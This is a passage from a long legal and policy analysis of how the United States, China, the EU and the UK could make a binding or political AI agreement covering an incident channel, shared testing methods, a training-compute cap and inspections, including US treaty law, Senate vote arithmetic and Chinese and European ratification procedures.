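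The manual lists eight factors for choosing between a treaty and another kind of binding agreement, but does not weight them. The table applies the factors to the four clauses.

| Factor | Clauses (a) and (b) | Clauses (c) and (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments or risks for the whole nation | Small | Large |
| Intended effect on state laws | None | Possible, if a national cap replaces state rules |
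| Can operate without new legislation | Mostly | No |
| Past American practice | The 1963 hotline agreement did not go to the Senate | Major arms limits have nearly always been treaties |
| Preference of Congress | Probably satisfied with regular reports | Likely to want a vote |
| Formality desired | Low | High |
| Duration and urgency | Quick to start, easy to revise | Long enough to justify the cost of inspections |
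| International practice | Often informal | Usually a binding text |

These factors weigh against a purely presidential agreement for (c) and (d), but they do not clearly favour a treaty over an agreement approved by both houses. If officials disagree about the form, the department's treaty lawyers consider it first. In a serious case they consult other offices and, where appropriate, leaders in Congress. The secretary decides any question that remains, which can include whether the agreement goes to the Senate for a two-thirds vote.

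Circular 175 is an internal State Department rule, so a president who wants a quick deal can tell the secretary of state to approve it. And because the rule covers treaties and other binding agreements, a team drafting a political commitment may not have to produce the same legal analysis.

### Would a compute cap limit armaments?

Congress has restricted how the president can agree to arms control. Under Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, officials may commit the country to a "militarily significant" limit on its armed forces or armaments only under the treaty power or with further legislation. Congress first passed this rule in 1961 and has amended it since. If a cap on training compute falls under the rule, the president could not rely on a general statute to accept clause (c).

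The case for applying section 2573 is easiest to make if the cap covers military training runs. A government that agrees not to train a model above 3e26 operations for cyberattacks or battlefield planning has limited what its forces can use. A cap on civilian laboratories alone could have a similar effect, because the armed forces adapt models that those laboratories train for the public, and the Pentagon could not buy a larger model from an American company. National security agencies already test frontier models for cyber capabilities under secret criteria, which makes it harder for the executive branch to argue that the most capable models have no military significance.

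On the other hand, the statute refers to "armaments", and a general-purpose model that mostly writes software and answers questions is not an armament in the ordinary sense. Training compute is even further removed, since it is an input to making the model. Armies also depend on steel, fuel and satellites, so if a limit on any useful input counted as a limit on armaments, the statute would cover many environmental and trade agreements. A cap on training compute might also be set far above what any military project would use, and it would then be hard to call the limit militarily significant.

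The rule also applies to actions taken under "this chapter or any other Act". A president could argue that it therefore does not cover actions taken under the Constitution alone. Members of Congress would answer that this reading would make the rule easy to evade, and that Nixon submitted the 1972 freeze to both houses. A political commitment is a simpler way around the rule, because a promise without legal force arguably does not "obligate" the United States.

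Section 2573 probably covers a binding cap that applies to the armed forces, and probably does not cover one that exempts them. But China would have little reason to concede much in return for a cap that left out military runs. Exempting the armed forces to avoid section 2573 would also remove much of the value of clause (c).

Congress would have to pass a law to bind the laboratories anyway, and if that law expressly authorised the agreement, it would also satisfy section 2573. The dispute therefore matters mainly if a president claims that he can commit to the cap under existing powers.

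The arms control label would also affect who leads the talks. The next section of the U.S. Code, *Negotiation management*, makes the secretary of state primarily responsible for arms control negotiations, under the president's direction. In 2026 the treasury secretary proposed the AI incident channel with China. If the talks turned to a cap on training military AI, the State Department would have a statutory claim to take over.

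### The Case-Zablocki Act

Congress has mostly accepted executive agreements but insisted on knowing about them. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because members feared that presidents were bypassing the Senate, sometimes without telling Congress. The original act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of an executive agreement within 60 days after it entered into force.

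The 2022 amendment made the reports monthly and moved them earlier. Under the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, the secretary must send party leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every agreement that officials signed or otherwise finalised in the previous month. Congress can therefore see an agreement before it enters into force, while members still have time to oppose it. The reports must include annexes and side letters, so if negotiators put the compute cap figure in a side letter, Congress should still receive it, in a classified annex if necessary.

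The secretary must also describe any new law or regulation that the United States would need to carry out an agreement fully. For clause (c), this would be a useful official account of how far the laboratories remained free to exceed the cap. In a separate provision, Congress expresses the view that the executive branch should not promise another country specific legislative wording unless Congress has authorised it. This is only an opinion, but a delegation that agreed the exact text of an American AI statute with China would annoy the members of Congress who had to pass it.

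For each agreement, the secretary must cite the legal authority, down to the article or subsection where possible, and explain any reliance on Article II. But the Congressional Research Service found that the State Department often explains its reliance on Article II in only a few words in brackets, such as "conduct of foreign relations". When it cites a statute as well, it does not say whether each source would be enough on its own. A senator who wanted to know why the president could accept clause (d) without a vote might learn little from such an entry.

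The 2022 amendment also covers non-binding instruments for the first time. The secretary must report those that are significant for American foreign policy, and any others that a senior member of either committee asks for. The State Department's rules for judging significance refer to:

- importance to relations with another country;
- effects on the rights or duties of people in the United States;
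- any need to change American law;
- new commitments or risks for the whole nation;
- interest from Congress or the public.

An AI commitment with China would meet the first and last of these tests even if it contained only clause (a). A promise to hold laboratories to a compute cap would probably meet all five.

However, some legal scholars, drawing on empirical research, suspect that the act's exemption for defence and intelligence instruments keeps a considerable number of them from view. The exemption depends on whose authority officials use to conclude an instrument, not on its subject. The State Department reported the understanding on military AI, presumably because diplomats concluded it under the president's general power.

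The act also leaves a gap for spoken promises. It requires officials to put the substance of an oral international agreement in writing, but has no such express rule for oral non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service calls this a potential ambiguity, because a court might infer that Congress left out non-binding instruments on purpose. The gap may cover the promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. If that promise was a political understanding, American officials could argue that the act did not require them to write it down. They could also argue that it does not have to be reported if the Pentagon carries it out under its own authority.

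The planned AI incident channel with China would be easier for Congress to follow if it were based on a written text. The Treasury would have to give that text to the State Department within 15 days, and Congress should then receive it in the next monthly report. The public should see the text within about 120 days after it takes effect, unless it contains classified information.

Compliance with the act has been uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that its reports be more timely and complete. The publisher of *Lawfare*, a national security law website, has sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all. On 31 August 2026 a federal court in Washington rejected most of the government's arguments for dismissing the case. The court accepted that the publisher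 could sue because it alleged that it had been denied information the act requires the department to publish.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, breaking the State Department's rules on reporting agreements to Congress does not affect an agreement's validity in American or international law. China could therefore still rely on a compute cap that was never reported to Congress.

### Can a vote of both houses replace a treaty?

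Scholars disagree about whether Congress can approve by ordinary law an agreement that the Constitution seems to leave to two thirds of the Senate. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard constitutional lawyer, argued in a 1995 article that it cannot, because the treaty clause is exclusive. On this view, the framers made it hard to bind the country and gave the decision to the president and the Senate. The two-thirds rule would offer no protection if a president could choose an easier vote whenever he lacked 67 senators. Westel Willoughby wrote in an older treatise that it was "almost too clear for argument" that Congress has no part in the treaty power.

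Myres McDougal and Asher Lans argued the opposite in 1945, calling the two forms interchangeable. Their side can point to another part of the Constitution, which forbids American states to enter any "treaty" but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. This suggests that the framers knew of international agreements that were not treaties, but it leaves unclear which subjects belonged in which group.

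The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which gives the executive branch legal advice from within the Justice Department, sided with McDougal and Lans. It was asked whether Congress could authorise the president to change the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty substantially without the Senate's two-thirds vote. It reasoned that the president already has broad powers over foreign affairs, that Congress can add its own powers over war, defence and legislation, and that countries that are parties to a treaty may agree to change it. It concluded that the president could make the change by executive agreement if Congress authorised it and the other country consented.

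The office cited past practice to support this. Congress approved the 1972 missile freeze by joint resolution, and in 1975 it approved agreements with Egypt and Israel that committed Americans to help run an early-warning system in Sinai. The office also read section 2573 as giving the president two options, because the section mentions both legislation and the treaty power. The Senate seemed to accept this choice in 1988, when it approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and said that the president could adopt a new interpretation of the treaty either with the Senate's consent or under a statute.

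This is good evidence that the political branches accept the practice, but the Constitution's meaning is less certain. The office works for the president, who gains from having a second route. Lawyers for the House, which has no vote on treaties, reached the same conclusion in a 1985 memorandum. The office relied on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1892 and 1928, but both concerned tariffs, which are very different from military limits. In 1988, a State Department lawyer who thought both routes lawful noted that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. According to the American Law Institute's draft, the boundary is unclear and contested, and the political branches have mostly settled it between themselves.

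Approval by both houses is easier to justify for a cap on private laboratories than for a missile limit, because Congress regulates commerce and could probably impose the cap by statute even if no other country did the same. In approving the agreement, both houses would be promising China to keep a law they already had the power to pass. Someone who accepts Tribe's view could object to the promise itself, because it gives a foreign government a legal claim that outlasts the statute. That objection would be stronger if the agreement also limited the armed forces or allowed Chinese inspectors into military sites.

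### A route for each clause

For clause (a), a political commitment is enough at first, because the American duty officers work for the president, who can order them to send notices. If the two governments later wanted a binding duty, the president could probably accept it on his own authority. The 1963 hotline agreement with the Soviet Union, made without Senate approval, is a close precedent. Congress would have to act if the clause required companies to report incidents to their government.

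Clause (b) also suits a political commitment, since CAISI can share its own methods without a legal obligation. Officials could make a binding agency-level agreement if they found a statute that covered it, but this would take longer to prepare and would add little.

Clause (c) should go to both houses in a single bill that approves the agreement, sets the cap for American laboratories and gives a regulator the power to enforce it. Such a bill would satisfy section 2573 and prevent the United States from promising China a cap that American companies had no legal duty to follow. If the Senate approved a treaty first, the House could still refuse to pass the domestic law, which would put the United States in breach if the treaty were already in force. A two-thirds vote in the Senate would be a stronger sign of lasting support, which is a reason to seek a large majority for the bill but not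 to make one a legal requirement.

Clause (d) should be in the same bill, because inspectors need a legal right to enter private buildings and the cap is hard to trust without inspections. The strongest argument for a treaty is that the Senate approved the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections as one, with a separate law to carry it out, and senators may expect the same for Chinese inspections of American data centres. A president who ignored that expectation might lose votes he needed for the bill. If at least 67 senators were clearly willing to approve a treaty, the president could reasonably submit (c) and (d) as one and make its entry into force depend on the domestic law.

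The president could start parts (a) and (b) of the package at once and state in writing that (c) and (d) would bind the United States only after Congress acted.

### The Senate after the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate when the new Congress begins in January, according to The New Indian Express's *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats* (2026). The outgoing Senate has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. The table is based on all 100 senators voting.

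| Decision | Votes needed | Democrats needed if every Republican agrees, until January | Democrats needed if every Republican agrees, from January | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees, from January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 14 | 23 | 11 |
| End debate on a bill | 60 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 14 | 23 | 11 |

The Constitution requires approval of a treaty by two thirds of the senators present, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If ten senators were absent, 60 votes would be enough. Ending debate on a bill still takes 60 votes when senators are absent.

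If all Democrats were in favour, a bill would need four Republican votes, compared with eleven for a treaty. Some Democrats might still oppose the agreement because they wanted a stricter cap than the president had negotiated, worried about American laboratories or did not want to give him a success. A Republican president could probably persuade some of his own party, as Ronald Reagan did for the 1987 missile treaty, but even with all 44 Republicans he would need 16 Democrats to end debate on a bill.

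The president would also need the new Democratic majority's cooperation to get a vote, because the majority controls which measures reach the Senate floor (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). The party's priorities include health insurance subsidies, investigations of the administration and repeal of Trump's tariffs (UA.News, *Democrats will hold 56 seats in the US Senate*). Repealing the tariffs could complicate any package in which the president traded tariff relief for Chinese concessions on AI. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the unfinished tariff deal, new American curbs on AI chips and the political shift in Washington among the threats to the US-China détente.

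Trump can still commit his own officials to clauses (a) and (b). For (c) and (d), he can promise only to submit the text to Congress and campaign for it. Chinese negotiators who know the numbers have good reason to hold back their concessions until Congress votes. Trump could use the same numbers to argue for a higher cap, but he would be more believable if Democratic leaders had told the Chinese side the same thing.

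The new majority cannot impose a cap against the president's wishes either. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House to override his veto. They would need the same votes to overcome a veto of a bill forbidding him to make AI agreements without a vote in Congress, a restriction Congress has placed on some other agreements.

A review law modelled on the one for the Iran deal could give a regulator the power to enforce an AI agreement unless Congress disapproved it. The president could veto the disapproval, and 34 of the Senate's 44 Republicans could sustain the veto. But Congress would have to pass the review law first, which would require 60 senators to agree on the powers before they had seen the deal. Democrats would probably demand limits on those powers, such as a maximum cap and required inspections, and those limits would become part of the American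 negotiators' instructions.

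## Who can commit China, the European Union and the United Kingdom?

A foreign government negotiating with Washington has to guess how Congress will vote. In China, the legislature's vote is close to a formality once the leadership wants an agreement. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese negotiators speak for that leadership, or for the agencies that would have to carry out the agreement.

### How China makes a treaty

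Under China's constitution, the State Council concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which does most of the legislature's work between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The president then ratifies them in accordance with that decision and, unlike an American president, on paper has no choice.

China's 1990 treaty procedure law sets out the steps for making an agreement. Officials can make one in any of three names, and the name largely determines who controls the talks.

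| Made in the name of | Who prepares the Chinese draft | Who decides to negotiate and sign |
|---|---|---|
| The People's Republic | The foreign ministry, or another department jointly with it | The State Council |
| The government | The foreign ministry, or another department after consulting it | The State Council |
| A government department | The department, consulting the foreign ministry if necessary | The department itself, unless the matter is major or touches another department's powers |

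In that last case the decision goes to the State Council. A department would probably need the State Council's permission even for an exchange of testing methods, clause (b) of the four-clause example, because several Chinese bodies are involved in AI testing.

The approved draft works much like a mandate. If the talks require a major change, Article 5 requires the negotiators to send the revised draft back to the State Council. A Chinese delegation that asks for a recess after hearing a new figure for the compute cap may just be following this rule.

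Chinese law on full powers, the documents that authorise someone to sign a treaty, is close to the international rules, but it also lets the head of a department sign in that department's name without them. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks with the United States, would need full powers signed by the premier or the foreign minister to sign an AI agreement for the state or the government.

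The law also allows two ways of handling the problem of translating "training run". The parties to a bilateral treaty may add a text in a third language and let it prevail if the two official versions differ. For agreements on specific practical matters, they may use a single widely used language. The two governments could therefore write a technical annex on test methods in English alone, if China agreed.

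### What goes to the Standing Committee

Under Article 7, the Standing Committee decides on six kinds of agreement:

- political treaties, such as treaties of friendship or peace;
- agreements on territory and borders;
- agreements on extradition and judicial assistance;
- agreements that depart from Chinese law;
- agreements that the parties have made subject to ratification;
- others that require ratification.

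Some agreements outside this list need only the State Council's approval. The departments concerned merely file or register the rest after signature.

Clause (d), on inspections, would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, because foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre would run into laws on state secrets and data. It is less clear whether clause (c) would. China could argue that a cap contradicts no existing law, since no law gives laboratories a right to train models of any size. The official English translation refers to provisions "inconsistent with" Chinese laws, but the Chinese text, which prevails, covers provisions that merely differ from them. American negotiators could avoid the argument by stating in the agreement that it is subject to ratification, which puts it on the list automatically. If the two countries' procedures differ, as they would here, the agreement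 enters into force under Article 10 once each country has notified the other by diplomatic note that its procedures are complete.

In 2022 the State Council issued more detailed administrative measures, which took effect in January 2023. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), a report from the state news agency, they specify ten types of treaty for ratification. Legal staff in the departments concerned must check the text before signature and consult the justice ministry if it conflicts with Chinese law or China's existing treaties. The measures also set time limits for steps such as starting talks and submitting a text for review, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), a summary on a legal information site.

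Local governments cannot conclude treaties unless the constitution, a law or the State Council authorises them, so a foreign government could not arrange inspections with Shanghai alone. Hong Kong and Macao have separate procedures. The State Council can notify their governments that a treaty on diplomacy or defence will apply in their territories, and it normally asks for their views on multilateral treaties. An AI agreement should state whether it covers both territories. Otherwise, a company might move a prohibited training run to Hong Kong and claim that the agreement did not apply there.

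Outsiders can read these rules but see little of how officials wrote them. Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, recounts that the government published draft regulations under the 1990 law for comment in 2017, then did nothing more in public until it issued the 2022 measures in their place, without explanation. Chang, a researcher at a Taiwanese strategic studies society, still finds some transparency after signature, because China must compile its treaties and register them with the United Nations. Much of what Chinese leaders sign never becomes a treaty. Xi Jinping's trip to France, Serbia and Hungary in May 2024 produced as many as 64 documents, including memorandums and letters of intent between ministries.

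The Standing Committee is not known for voting down treaties, but China's leaders can delay ratification after signing. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has ratified neither. The United States should not treat a Chinese signature on clause (c) as a promise of ratification just because the legislature is obedient.

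### The Party decides first

China's state institutions act on policy that the Communist Party has already settled, and a statute has reflected this since 2023. Article 9 of the Foreign Relations Law gives the "central" leading body for foreign affairs the tasks of making decisions, coordinating policy and supervising how others carry it out. The SOAS China Institute (2023), at the University of London, explains that "central" in such a title indicates a Party body, whereas government bodies are called "national". Later articles cover the state institutions. In the translation hosted by China Briefing (2023), a business advisory publication, the State Council still "concludes treaties and agreements" under Article 12, and a separate article covers the Central Military Commission's exchanges with foreign armed forces.

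*China's Foreign Relations Law* (2023), an analysis on NPC Observer, a website about the Chinese legislature, describes the legislature's powers under the new law as reflecting existing practice. The law as passed did make one legal change by forbidding treaties that conflict with the constitution. According to a research opinion by the legislature's constitutional office, the draft was the first statute to define how treaties relate to the constitution.

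The leading body is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Its office carries out the commission's decisions and coordinates the ministries. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* rates the office as more influential than its formal rank suggests, because its head also sits on the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group of about two dozen people. Wang Yi already ran the office when he became foreign minister again in July 2023. His seniority in foreign policy came from the Party post, and a later foreign minister without that post would have less influence.

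A smaller group, the Politburo Standing Committee, makes the Party's biggest decisions. According to Asia Society in 2024, its seven members included Xi, the premier and the chairman of the legislature's Standing Committee. They meet about once a week, and Xi sets the agenda. The heads of all three institutions that handle a treaty under the constitution are therefore members, and can settle their positions before the formal process starts. This is the main reason to expect little trouble at ratification.

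Under the 2022 measures, officials must also report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests. A cap on frontier AI would surely qualify, because it would affect economic growth and security. The public summary of the measures mentions only reporting, not approval, but it is hard to imagine the State Council proceeding if the Party leadership objected.

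### What the ministries can promise

The Chinese officials whom foreigners meet usually come from the foreign or commerce ministry. According to the Asia Society analysis of the AI talks, the foreign ministry is unlikely to be able to direct the armed forces or the internet regulator, and the commerce ministry is only slightly better placed. The commerce ministry can use export controls and trade measures, which give it real influence in cross-border technology disputes, but the planning commission outranks it and can step in on sensitive cases.

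In China, several senior politicians share authority over AI. In the think tank's account, Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the internet regulator, whose registration system screens generative AI services. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, oversees science policy and economic planning. Another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, supervises industry, including the ministry that sets hardware standards. He Lifeng handles finance and trade talks with the United States. None of the four could commit China to an entire agreement on his own authority, and the think tank suggests that Xi has divided the work this way deliberately.

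This evidence is limited because it comes from outside analysts who infer influence from job titles and career networks, and a direct instruction from Xi could override that influence. The analysis also finds that expertise and authority are separated in the US government, so the separation does not come from one-party rule alone. Article 5 of the 1990 law is better evidence for the general point, since it forbids a department to decide matters within another department's powers by itself.

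The risk for the other side is that the foreign minister's signature binds China but the agencies do not carry out the obligation. A careful negotiator would ask which Chinese agency will carry out each clause, try to get that agency's officials into the delegation, and ask whether the State Council has approved the draft. A refusal to name an agency for clause (d) would suggest that the clause may not be carried out.

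### Article 218, step by step

Google DeepMind, based in London but American-owned, is the only laboratory in the European Union or the United Kingdom that matches the American leaders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats France as a borderline case because the Paris company Mistral trains general-purpose models. On published estimates, however, Mistral has not used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, so a cap of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> would not yet affect it. Europe matters to such a cap mainly as a market and as a place to build data centres. If the United States and China limited training at home, companies might move their largest runs to a country that had not joined the agreement.

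Suppose, then, that the EU wants to join the four-clause agreement. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the procedure:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends opening talks. If the agreement is exclusively or mainly about foreign and security policy, the EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, does so instead.
2. The Council, in which ministers from the 27 member states vote, authorises the talks and names the negotiator. It can issue negotiating directives and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult.
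3. When the text is ready, the Council authorises signature and, if necessary, provisional application.
4. The European Parliament votes on whether to consent, if the agreement falls into one of several categories.
5. The Council concludes the agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification.

The European Parliament must consent to agreements in fields where it makes law jointly with the Council, among other cases. The EU passed its AI Act that way, so clause (c) would need Parliament's consent. Parliament can only accept or reject the text, but it has used this power to force changes. In February 2010 it voted by 378 to 196 against an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank-transfer data, days after the agreement had begun to apply provisionally. The EU and the United States negotiated more safeguards, and Parliament approved the new version that July.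 Parliament could also object to sharing data from clause (d) inspections with the United States.

The Council does not need Parliament's consent for an agreement that concerns only foreign and security policy. The two institutions have disputed which agreements qualify. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that an agreement with Mauritius on the transfer of suspected pirates did, so Parliament's consent was unnecessary. But it annulled the Council's decision because the Council had not informed Parliament promptly and fully, which Article 218 requires even for such agreements. The choice of legal basis also affects voting in the Council, which usually decides by qualified majority but must be unanimous on most foreign and security policy. Hungary, or any other single government, could therefore veto an agreement presented as arms control but not one presented as market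 regulation.

A qualified majority on a Commission proposal requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more states can block a decision if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and the Netherlands together have about 38 per cent, so they would need only one more state, however small, to block a cap they thought harmful to their industries.

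Before the EU concludes an agreement, a member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. If the Court answers no, the agreement cannot enter into force unless it or the treaties are amended.

### When all 27 member states must ratify

The EU can conclude an agreement alone if it has exclusive power over everything the agreement covers. It has that power over trade, and wherever an agreement might affect common EU rules or alter their scope. If part of the text lies within the member states' own powers, they usually become parties too, and the result is called a mixed agreement. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, which in Belgium can involve regional parliaments.

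Mixed agreements are slow and easy to obstruct. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but several member states had still not ratified it years later.

A few provisions can be enough to make an EU agreement require the member states' participation. In 2017 the Court advised that the planned agreement with Singapore required it because of provisions on certain investments and on disputes between investors and states. The EU moved the investment provisions into a separate agreement and concluded the trade agreement without the member states. The trade agreement entered into force in 2019. Negotiators could split the four-clause package in the same way.

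National security is the most likely dividing line between EU and member state powers over AI. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves it as the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU could therefore accept a cap on commercial laboratories in France, but only France could promise inspectors access to a French defence ministry computing site.

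France probably could not agree on its own to cap training compute at its commercial laboratories. Where the EU's power over an agreement is exclusive, member states may act only with its authorisation. The Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in 2014, when it annulled a decision that let the EU and its member states jointly negotiate a Council of Europe treaty on broadcasters' rights, because EU law already covered most of the subject. How far this precedent reaches is somewhat uncertain, since the AI Act regulates large models without capping training compute. But a national cap could clearly affect how the EU's common rules work.

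Commercial data centres with secret customers would fall on the boundary between EU law and member states' responsibility for national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when governments ordered telecommunications companies to hand over data for national security purposes. On that reasoning, a member state could not exempt a private data centre from an EU inspection rule merely by citing national security. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, however, it could still withhold information if it considered disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so inspectors might be allowed into the data centre but not shown the customer's records.

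### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding AI treaty has already gone through much of this procedure. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI.

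In November 2022 the Council of the EU authorised the European Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention on the EU's behalf. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. No EU member state signed separately that day, because the Commission and the Council of the EU treated the subject as one on which the EU would act alone. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, which required the European Parliament's consent.

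China did not take part in the negotiations. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part, five of them Latin American. Schwab and colleagues point out that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana did not join the Council's AI committee as observers until 2025, after the text had opened for signature.

Article 3 of the convention shows what the negotiators gave up to reach agreement:

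- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- **Research.** The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
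- **Private firms.** The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks, but it may choose between applying the convention's obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can change it later.

The treatment of private firms was a compromise between governments that wanted the same rules for companies and governments that did not. It lets one party comply by passing a statute and another perhaps by issuing guidance. The research exemption would be even more damaging for clause (c). A training run happens before a model is available to anyone, so a treaty with this wording would leave out most of what a compute cap is meant to control.

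The convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. National laws have not made up for this. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and it counts legal provisions rather than measuring how well they work.

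The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. That threshold is low, and the convention leaves each party so much discretion that a government risks little by ratifying it. Clauses (c) and (d) would require much more. The convention is evidence that the EU can negotiate a binding AI treaty as a single party, but it provides little evidence of whether European governments would accept a limit on training or foreign inspectors.

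### The United Kingdom

In Britain the government makes treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without an act of Parliament. Ministers decide whether to open talks, write the negotiators' instructions and authorise signature, and Parliament does not vote on a negotiating mandate.

The UK Parliament's role comes between signature and ratification, under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The government must publish the treaty and lay it before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum. It may ratify after 21 sitting days if neither House has voted against ratification. The Act counts only days on which both Houses sit. The period therefore lasts about five weeks when they sit four days a week, and far longer if it runs into the summer recess.

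The House of Commons has more power over ratification than the House of Lords. If only the Lords objects, ministers can ratify anyway after explaining why. If the Commons objects, ministers must publish their reasons for ratifying and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, and could in theory block a treaty forever by repeating the vote. In practice, the government controls most of the Commons' timetable and the Act does not guarantee a debate, so a government with a secure majority is unlikely to be blocked.

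The Act leaves ministers other ways around a vote. In exceptional cases they can ratify a treaty without waiting, if neither House has already objected. The Act also covers only treaties that need ratification or a similar later step, so the 21 days would not apply if Britain joined an agreement on clause (a) that bound it on signature.

Parliament has much more control over legislation. Clauses (c) and (d) would need a statute, because a treaty does not by itself change British law. Governments usually get the statute passed before ratifying. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month. For an AI cap, the debate on the bill would probably matter more than the 21 days.

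The Act does not cover memoranda of understanding, which the British government treats as politically but not legally binding. Ministers have no statutory duty to publish them or lay them before Parliament. In the United States, by contrast, the secretary of state must report significant non-binding texts to Congress.

The UK's asylum arrangement with Rwanda shows how much an agreement's form matters. In April 2022 the two governments set it out in a memorandum, and Parliament had no vote on it. After the UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, the government put new guarantees into a treaty. The Act applied to the treaty, which therefore received a public examination that the memorandum had not. In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that ministers should not ratify the treaty until the promised protections were working, but the Lords could not stop ratification,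 and the government ratified it three months later.

### Who would decide on a cap and inspections

The first three rows of the table assume a binding agreement that contains clauses (c) and (d). The last row covers a political commitment on the same subjects.

| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | The foreign ministry or another department, from a draft approved by the State Council | The Commission, under the Council's directives. Member states speak for their own national security sites. | Ministers and their officials |
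| Who approves | The State Council, then the legislature's Standing Committee | The Council and Parliament, and every member state if the agreement is mixed | Ministers, after 21 sitting days. Parliament must also pass any new law. |
| Who can block | The Party leadership, at any stage | Parliament, a blocking minority in the Council or an adverse opinion from the Court. In a mixed agreement, any member state can withhold its own ratification. | The House of Commons. The Lords can only delay ratification, and can delay most bills. |
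| Who can make a political commitment | Xi or the premier. A ministry can speak only for its own field. | The Commission, but only with the Council's approval | Ministers alone |

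## How can an agreement between states bind AI laboratories?

If the United States and China ratified a treaty capping compute, it would bind the two states but not OpenAI or the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Treaties bind states, and companies normally have to obey them only when domestic law requires it. How much new law a government needs depends on its constitution and the powers it already has.

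### When a treaty is already domestic law

Courts in some countries can apply certain treaty provisions without a statute, which European lawyers call direct effect. The EU's Court of Justice allows it only if an obligation is clear, precise and does not depend on a later measure. "No laboratory may train a model above 3e26 operations" might pass that test, but "Each party shall take measures to limit training" would not, because it depends on measures each party has yet to take.

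American lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can enforce it without further legislation. The leading case concerned José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. The authorities had not told him of his right to have his consulate informed of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and that American courts had to reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but a Texas court refused.

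In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's judgments. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. It also noted that the Charter's remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. President George W. Bush could not make the judgment binding on Texas himself, because turning such a promise into domestic law is up to Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of the international judgment.

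If clause (c) used similar wording, a president could not order a laboratory to stop a training run merely by citing the treaty. Negotiators could try to make the clause self-executing, and the Senate could approve it on that basis. But American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend public money by itself, so the House would still have to approve the penalties and the inspectors' budget.

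### What Congress may enact

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so an opponent of a training cap might argue that the subject belongs to the states. Much of the answer comes from a dispute about migratory birds. Congress had restricted hunting them, and two federal courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that crossed the Canadian border, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out, which Missouri challenged in court.

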